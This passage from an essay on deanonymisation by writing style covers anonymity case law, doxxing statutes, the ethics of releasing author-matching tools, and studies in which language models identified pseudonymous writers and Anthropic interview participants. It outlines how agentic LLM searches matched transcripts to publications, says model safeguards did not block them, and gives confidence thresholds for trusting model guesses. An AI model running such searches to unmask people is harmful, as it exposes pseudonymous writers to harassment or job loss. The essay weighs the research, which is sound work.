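4. Produce enough evidence to support each part of it.

The judge then weighs the writer's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the plaintiff's case and the need to disclose the writer's name. The court refused to identify the writer in that case because the company had not shown that his posts had harmed it.

Delaware's Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), in which a town councilman wanted the name of someone who had insulted him on a local site. It still required notice, along with enough evidence for the claim to survive an early attempt to dismiss it without a trial. The court thought this made a separate weighing unnecessary. It refused to order the name revealed because reasonable readers would have taken the posts as opinion. Other courts use one of the two tests or a variation,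 and some require less.

Suppose greyheron complains about staffing at her hospital, and the hospital wants to identify her. If it sues and asks Reddit for her name, she should receive a warning. She can have a lawyer argue for her as Jane Doe, and the hospital must show that it has a real case before a judge will enforce the request. Many such requests would fail, because criticism of an employer is often true or a matter of opinion.

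*Dendrite* protects greyheron only from people who need a court's help to find her. The hospital can avoid the court process by comparing her posts with its staff's emails. It then doesn't have to sue or warn her, and no judge considers whether she said anything unlawful. Zhang and Zhang's experiment suggests that an employer with samples from every likely writer has a good chance of getting the right name onto a short list. If the hospital acts on a wrong match, another nurse may lose her job and never learn why.

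The government can use the same shortcut. An agency that runs LUAR on public posts forces nobody to speak, so *McIntyre* does not directly forbid it. A writer could argue that officials had unmasked her to punish her for her opinions, which the First Amendment restricts, but she would first have to learn that they had unmasked her. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a technical paper, compares style profiles to metadata, such as records of who called whom, and argues that both fall into a legal grey area. The comparison is reasonable, but the paper is not a legal authority. China has less need of the technique against users of its own platforms because it makes them register under their real names, as *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) notes.

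### Writing style as evidence in court

Courts have examined writing style more closely when investigators asked a judge to act on it. In April 1996 FBI agents searched Theodore Kaczynski's cabin in Montana and found evidence that he was the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Their warrant application relied partly on similarities between the bomber's published manifesto and letters Kaczynski had written to his family. His lawyers challenged the comparison, but the trial judge upheld the search, which required much less evidence than proving his guilt would have.

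Stylometry can also help someone deny authorship. Paul Ceglia sued for a large share of Facebook, relying on a contract and on emails that he said Mark Zuckerberg had sent him. Facebook hired Gerald McMenamin, the linguist who later doubted the QAnon analysis. He compared the disputed emails with others known to be Zuckerberg's and concluded that Zuckerberg probably had not written the disputed ones. The court dismissed the case in 2014 after finding, mostly from other forensic evidence, that Ceglia had fabricated the contract.

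In both cases the opposing side could examine the method and respond to it. The official whom the White House wrongly suspected of being Anonymous could not, because the investigators never published their analysis.

### Doxxing laws

Several countries have made it a crime to expose someone's personal details in order to harm them.

| Place | Year | What the law forbids | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
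| Germany | 2021 | Spreading personal data in a way suited and intended to expose someone to crime | 2 years, or 3 if the data were not publicly available |
| Hong Kong | 2021 | Disclosing personal data without consent, intending harm or reckless about it | 2 years, or 5 if harm follows |
| Netherlands | 2024 | Obtaining or spreading identifying data in order to frighten, seriously harass or hinder someone at work | 2 years |
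| Australia | 2024 | Publishing personal data in a way that reasonable people would find menacing or harassing | 6 years, or 7 if aimed at a group because of race, religion or a similar trait |

Most of these laws apply when someone publishes or passes on the data, so they would cover the man on the drinking forum when he posted the nurse's name and address. If he named the wrong woman, they could protect her too, since he would still have spread a real person's details. They are unlikely to cover the researcher, who doesn't intend to frighten anyone, or someone who only announces that lugger52 and greyheron are the same person. That announcement could still seriously harm the nurse, because anyone who already knows she is lugger52 would learn that she has a drinking problem.

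Such laws are hard to get right because exposing people can also be legitimate. Hong Kong passed its law after protesters and their opponents published each other's details in 2019, and critics feared that the government would use it against journalists and activists. A requirement to prove harmful intent gives reporters some protection, but they have less where recklessness is enough. In the United States, publishing a true name is usually protected speech, so states have mostly tied their laws to threats or harassment. Illinois has allowed victims of doxxing to sue since 2024. The nurse could therefore have a claim there against someone who published her name to harass her, but the state's biometric law does not let her sue over the writing profile used to identify her.

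The Dutch law goes furthest, because it covers obtaining the data. A former partner who unmasked greyheron to frighten her would commit the offence before he told anyone. But the nurse would have to find out that he had searched, and prosecutors would have to prove why he did it.

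## Whether to publish the methods, models and data

Doxxing laws punish the person who exposes someone, and data protection law mainly regulates whoever handles the posts. Neither settles whether matching software should be released, so the people who build it mostly decide for themselves, and their decisions differ widely.

| Work | What its makers released | What they held back | What a stranger can do with it |
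|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR, the author-recognition network (2021) | Code and trained weights, free even for commercial use | Nothing important | Compare any two accounts on their own computer |
| costco's Hacker News site (2022) | A search page, now gone | The code | Nothing, now that the page is gone |
| antirez's Hacker News tool (2025) | A demonstration, the code and instructions | Nothing important | Rebuild the search or adapt it to another site |
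| The escort adverts, IDTraffickers (2023) | The method and results | The adverts, except for researchers who sign agreements | Read the results or apply for the data |
| Lermen and colleagues (February 2026) | A general description and results | Code, exact prompts, the search agent and the datasets | Write their own version from the description |
| Iyyer's team (November 2026) | The prompt and code | The models' guesses about authors, and the private reviews | Give the prompt and a text to a commercial model |

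Both 2026 teams wanted to warn people, but Iyyer's team published its prompt and Lermen and colleagues did not publish theirs. The amount of work each release would save a searcher helps explain the difference. Iyyer's team asked a model who wrote a text, which Kelsey Piper had already done without anyone's help. Lermen and colleagues combined several models and tuned each stage, so their code would save a searcher much more work.

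The releases also differ in whether their makers can withdraw them. costco could close a website, and antirez can still switch off his demonstration, but nobody can recall LUAR's weights, even if the team that trained them comes to regret the release.

### The Anthropic interviews

A published dataset is just as hard to withdraw. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses its model Claude to interview people without a human interviewer. The company tested it by interviewing 1,250 people about how they use AI at work, of whom 1,000 came from a general range of jobs, 125 worked in creative professions and 125 were scientists. Anthropic (2025) reported that it recruited them through crowdwork sites and that all agreed to the public release of their transcripts. It published the transcripts with some details removed.

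Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, found her first matches within a day. Li (2026) explains in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that the interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result. If the scientist had published that project, the description could lead to the paper and its authors.

Li found 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work and had a language model search the web for matching publications. The model gave seven matches its highest confidence rating. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and accepted six. The seventh scientist's project was probably still under review, but the search had found earlier papers by many of the same people. That scientist will be easier to identify once the paper is published, even if the dataset doesn't change.

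Li tied six of the 24 interviews to a particular publication, which is slightly different from identifying six people. Linking an interview to a thesis identifies the scientist, because a thesis has one author. Linking it to a paper with five authors leaves five possibilities, though someone who knows the team could probably work out which of them was interviewed.

Each of the 24 attempts cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent these searches.

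In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues tried their own agent on the same transcripts. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and the agent proposed names for 11 of them. They had no list of right answers, so they checked the names by hand. They rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record, and accepted nine.

This kind of check can catch a wrong field or date, but it can't easily distinguish two co-authors of the same paper, because both fit a description of the project. The team concedes that nobody can fully verify either its count or Li's. The rates of 9 in 33 and 6 in 24 are also hard to compare, because the two studies chose their interviews differently. As shares of all 125 scientists, the two counts are about 7% and 5%.

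These scientists were the only people in the February study whose names were really hidden. In their ethics statement, the researchers point out that Li had already carried out a similar attack in an earlier paper. But they accepted nine matches and Li accepted six, so at least three of the scientists they matched were not among Li's. They published no names and changed the details in the one example they show.

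### What Anthropic answered

Li reports that some of the scientists had doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. Co-authors who recognised a participant's project could stop trusting the participant, who might never learn that the interview was the cause.

On 5 December, the day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic asking it to take the dataset down at least temporarily, explain the risk to the participants and ask for their consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then changed the dataset's description to say that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had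 done nothing more by 8 January 2026.

In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson repeated the point about consent and added that the company had not attributed any answer to an individual. The spokesperson said the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" where people do expect anonymity.

Anthropic's defence has some force, because its participants agreed to publication, which is more than researchers have obtained from the Reddit users in their datasets. But agreeing to publish an unsigned interview is different from agreeing to be identified by it. The script for the general-workforce interviews included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Many would take that as a promise of anonymity, although it can also mean only that Anthropic itself will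 not name them. Li notes that the company has not published the full consent process, so outsiders can't tell which meaning participants had in mind.

The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard to follow. In several of Li's matches, no single answer identified the scientist, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together fitted only one project. To stay anonymous, the scientist would have had to foresee which details a search could combine while answering questions designed to get more of them.

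Under the terms for interviews held since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may publish "de-identified responses", or share them with selected researchers and journalists, depending on what each participant chooses during the session. Asking each person is an improvement, but removing identifying details failed in December, and Anthropic does not explain in the terms how it will do this better or mention Li's findings. More is at stake now that Anthropic has used the tool for a study of almost 81,000 people in 159 countries.

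The company has handled ordinary conversations with Claude more cautiously. In a pilot, researchers at three outside research institutions designed their own studies, but Anthropic kept all the raw conversations and the computing on its own servers. Strangers therefore have no copy to search. However, the researchers depend on the company for every answer, which they would not if the dataset were public.

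### Whether the capability already exists

Li, Lermen's team and Iyyer's team defend publishing their findings in much the same way. They say that anyone can already do this, so a paper adds little danger, and that people and companies who know about the danger can protect themselves.

The claim that the capability already exists is strongest for Iyyer's team, which trained no model and used only commercial and freely available ones. Anyone can paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, and several journalists and bloggers had done so months earlier. The models could have named just as many people if the team had not published.

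The case for publishing is weaker for a network like LUAR. Before its release, someone who wanted to link accounts the same way would have needed a million users' posts, suitable computers and the knowledge to train a network. Researchers who publish trained weights give this ability to people who could not have trained the network themselves.

Lermen and colleagues fall between these cases. They used only public embedding models and standard commercial services, and say that any "moderately sophisticated actor" could do the same. That excludes many people. The nurse's former partner, for example, may be angry and patient but unable to program. The team expects that nearly everyone will be able to carry out the attack as models improve, and wants to warn people "while it is nontrivial to execute", which implies that not everyone can do it yet.

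Each release also makes the next one easier to defend. antirez was recreating a search that costco had shown could work, and Lermen's team could point to Li's earlier attack on the interviews. Each release seems to add little to the one before, but together they have made author matching, once limited to a few laboratories, available to anyone with a laptop. A single team can't do much about this, because AI companies improve their general models whether or not anyone publishes a paper about deanonymisation.

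### How much a publication adds

A paper can show that a method works, explain how, report how often it is right, or include a program that runs it. These add different amounts of risk, and the argument that "the capability already exists" is a stronger reason to publish some of them than others.

Lermen and colleagues say that releasing their code would "needlessly make it trivial" to try the attack on people who really are anonymous. This implies that the attack is not trivial without the code, yet they also claim that publishing adds little risk. The two claims are consistent if publishing a finding adds little risk and releasing a working tool adds much more, which fits what they chose to release.

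The Hacker News search tool supports the second half of that view. Its methods were decades old, but few people used them until costco put up a page with a search box. The work of writing a program had protected Hacker News users from people who were merely curious.

Withholding code gives less protection against a capable searcher. Li got her first matches in a day without anyone else's program, and she found that an ordinary chat service with web search worked about as well as her own software. Programming assistants can also turn a written description into working code, so the protection will shrink. Withholding code still gives the nurse some protection, because the people she has most reason to fear, a man from the drinking forum and a former partner, are unlikely to build a matching program but might use one that somebody else had built.

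Accuracy figures can help a harasser too. Iyyer's team reported that Claude Fable 5.2 was usually right on the public texts they tested when it gave a confidence of 25% or more. A harasser who reads this learns which answers to act on. But the same paper can help someone the model has wrongly named, because it shows that a less confident answer is poor evidence. Without published error rates, an accused person has little with which to dispute the model's answer.

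### Whether a warning helps

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. Li followed this custom and warned Anthropic, which could have taken the transcripts down. It did not, though the warning may have helped later participants. Removal became less effective from the first day, because anyone who had already downloaded the file would still have had a copy.

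Iyyer's team told Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing. The companies could make their models decline such questions more often, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect this kind of misuse.

Iyyer's team argues that delaying publication would not have made writers safer and would only have kept them from knowing about the risk. This is right if nobody could have used the time. But a few months might be enough for a company to change how its models answer, or for a conference to change what it puts online. The paper does not say how much notice the companies had.

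A published finding can also prompt defences that nobody would otherwise think worthwhile. Conference organisers had little reason to think that a page thanking reviewers put anybody at risk until Fable 5.2 identified many more ICML reviewers with the conference's public list of names than without it. They could now stop publishing such lists, or delay them until the reviews matter less.

A warning helps people protect their future writing much more than their past writing. The nurse can stop mentioning the collie, but the scientists in the interviews could do nothing about transcripts that Anthropic had already released.

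Warnings can also do harm. Lermen and colleagues list the chilling of free speech among the possible harms of their work, since people who fear exposure may stop writing. They conclude that "Pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online." Someone in the nurse's position might leave the drinking forum because of this, though the forum may be helping her stay sober. The claim is broader than the evidence. Most of the tests involved people who had disclosed a great deal and who certainly had a match in the pool, and Fable 5.2 named almost none of the Reddit accounts that had not posted in the forum before. A warning that specifies who is at risk would do less harm than one addressed to everybody.

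Even so, secrecy would be worse for most writers. Intelligence agencies, AI companies and skilled stalkers can discover that these methods work by trying them. Ordinary forum members are the least likely to find out, and would go on trusting their usernames to hide their identities. That is a good reason to publish findings and error rates, but a much weaker reason to release a ready-made search tool, because people can understand the risk without running the software.

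### Posts that nobody offered for matching

The datasets behind these tools raise a separate question of consent. The million Reddit users whose comments trained LUAR were writing to other Reddit users, and the researchers did not ask their permission to train a program to recognise them. A person can accept strangers reading a comment without accepting a machine that uses it to find their other accounts, so the usual reply that the comments were already public does not settle the question.

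The researchers went ahead without consent because they could not realistically have asked a million people. That is no evidence that most of the users would have agreed.

Users can't easily withdraw their writing afterwards either, since deleting a comment doesn't remove it from the archives or from the networks trained on them. Ma and colleagues do more than most to protect users. They will honour reasonable requests to remove a post or an author they can find in their collection of 103,587 Reddit posts about financial hardship, and researchers given access must agree not to pass the posts on or link them with other sources.

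These rules make misuse less likely, but they also make removal requests less useful. Someone who once posted about being unable to pay the rent has no reason to suspect that the post is in a research collection, and since the collection isn't public, they can't check. A public dataset would let people look for their own posts, but it would also let anyone else find them.

Protest can get a dataset withdrawn. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, the site that also hosts LUAR, published a million public posts from the social network Bluesky for machine-learning research. Many users objected that nobody had asked them. He soon removed the posts and apologised, but the originals were still public, and other people then published larger collections from the same network.

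### Why defenders want the same data

Restricting data and models also makes protective research harder. When Ma and colleagues tested their rewriting system, LUAR identified who had written groups of 16 posts far more often than a method that counted characters and words. Researchers without LUAR or an equally good tool might have relied on the weaker method and told people they were much safer than they were.

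The same study tested its defence on the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of 681,288 posts by 19,320 people that researchers took from Blogger.com in August 2004. The corpus documentation lists 8,240 of these bloggers as aged 13 to 17. They are now in their thirties, and researchers still use their teenage posts to measure how well software recognises authors. Reusing old collections has a scientific benefit, because a new method is easier to judge on the data that earlier teams used. But it also means that a collection nobody would assemble so casually today can stay in use for decades.

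Withholding data makes results harder to check. Lermen and colleagues give two conflicting recall figures for what appears to be the same LinkedIn test. An outside team could build a similar test from the published description, but it can't rerun the original to find out which figure is right. The researchers acknowledge the conflict between privacy and exact reproducibility, and they put privacy first. That is a reasonable choice because the profiles belong to real people, but it gives readers reason to trust the general pattern more than any single percentage.

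Iyyer's team found a better compromise for texts that are already public. It published its prompt, so others can run it on the same kinds of text and compare the overall accuracy. It withheld its lists of guesses, which would have put real people's names beside texts they may not have written.

Researchers can also ask people to contribute their writing. The US intelligence programme HIATUS collected documents from people who wrote them for the study, and six reviewers gave Iyyer's team their own confidential reviews. Consent makes these collections easier to defend, but volunteers may not be representative. Fable 5.2 did about as well on the volunteers' reviews as on the ICML ones, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol did less than half as well on the volunteers' reviews. A study using only those reviews would have greatly understated the danger Sol posed to reviewers.

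Controlled access, like Anthropic's pilot, is another option. It would suit a researcher measuring how often a method succeeds, but it would be awkward for one studying why it fails, because that usually means reading the texts it got wrong. For example, Afroz and colleagues looked at the blogs themselves and discovered that many of their supposed same-author blogs were group blogs.

### Ethics boards and conference rules

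A university researcher may need approval from an ethics board before studying people. ETH Zurich's board approved the February study, and a board in the United States approved the analysis of the ICML reviews. But US federal rules tell a board to weigh the risks to the people in the study and not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An American board can therefore approve an experiment on 3,342 reviewers without considering whether publishing the paper will help someone unmask reviewers elsewhere.

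The same rules often don't apply to public posts. Where a researcher has no contact with the writers, the rules cover identifiable *private* information, and a comment on an open forum is usually not private. This made sense when a researcher could learn from a comment only what it said. But author matching can combine public comments to reveal a private fact, such as who is trying to stop drinking, and a board that treats each comment as harmless may never consider what the comments reveal together.

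The ICML reviews are an example of careful handling within these limits. Hal Daumé, the only person with access to them, sent the AI companies the text of each review without the reviewer's name or email address, and he did the scoring on his own side. The companies' terms for paid access bar them from training on such material. For the one model that anyone can download, he used only hosts that keep no data.

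The reviewers had not agreed to the experiment, and the study showed that removing their names protected them little, because the model that received the text could name the writers of more than half the reviews. Their main protection was the companies' promise about how they would use the text. Daumé already knew who wrote the reviews, so the added risk was probably small. Anyone without his records would have unmasked people by running the same test.

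Conferences apply their own rules. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lets its reviewers refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their code and data or explain why they can't. Lermen and colleagues include a section on each in their paper, and in the second they explain why they withheld the code. Under a rule like this, authors who withhold material must give reasons that others can criticise.

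But conference reviewers see a paper only after the experiments are over. Li and Iyyer's team both posted their papers online as preprints, which don't need a conference's permission. A conference can reject such a paper, but it can't withdraw copies people have already read or control model weights on a public website.

Independent programmers don't answer to a review board or a conference, but costco and jefftk still withheld more than the national laboratory and the university that released LUAR.
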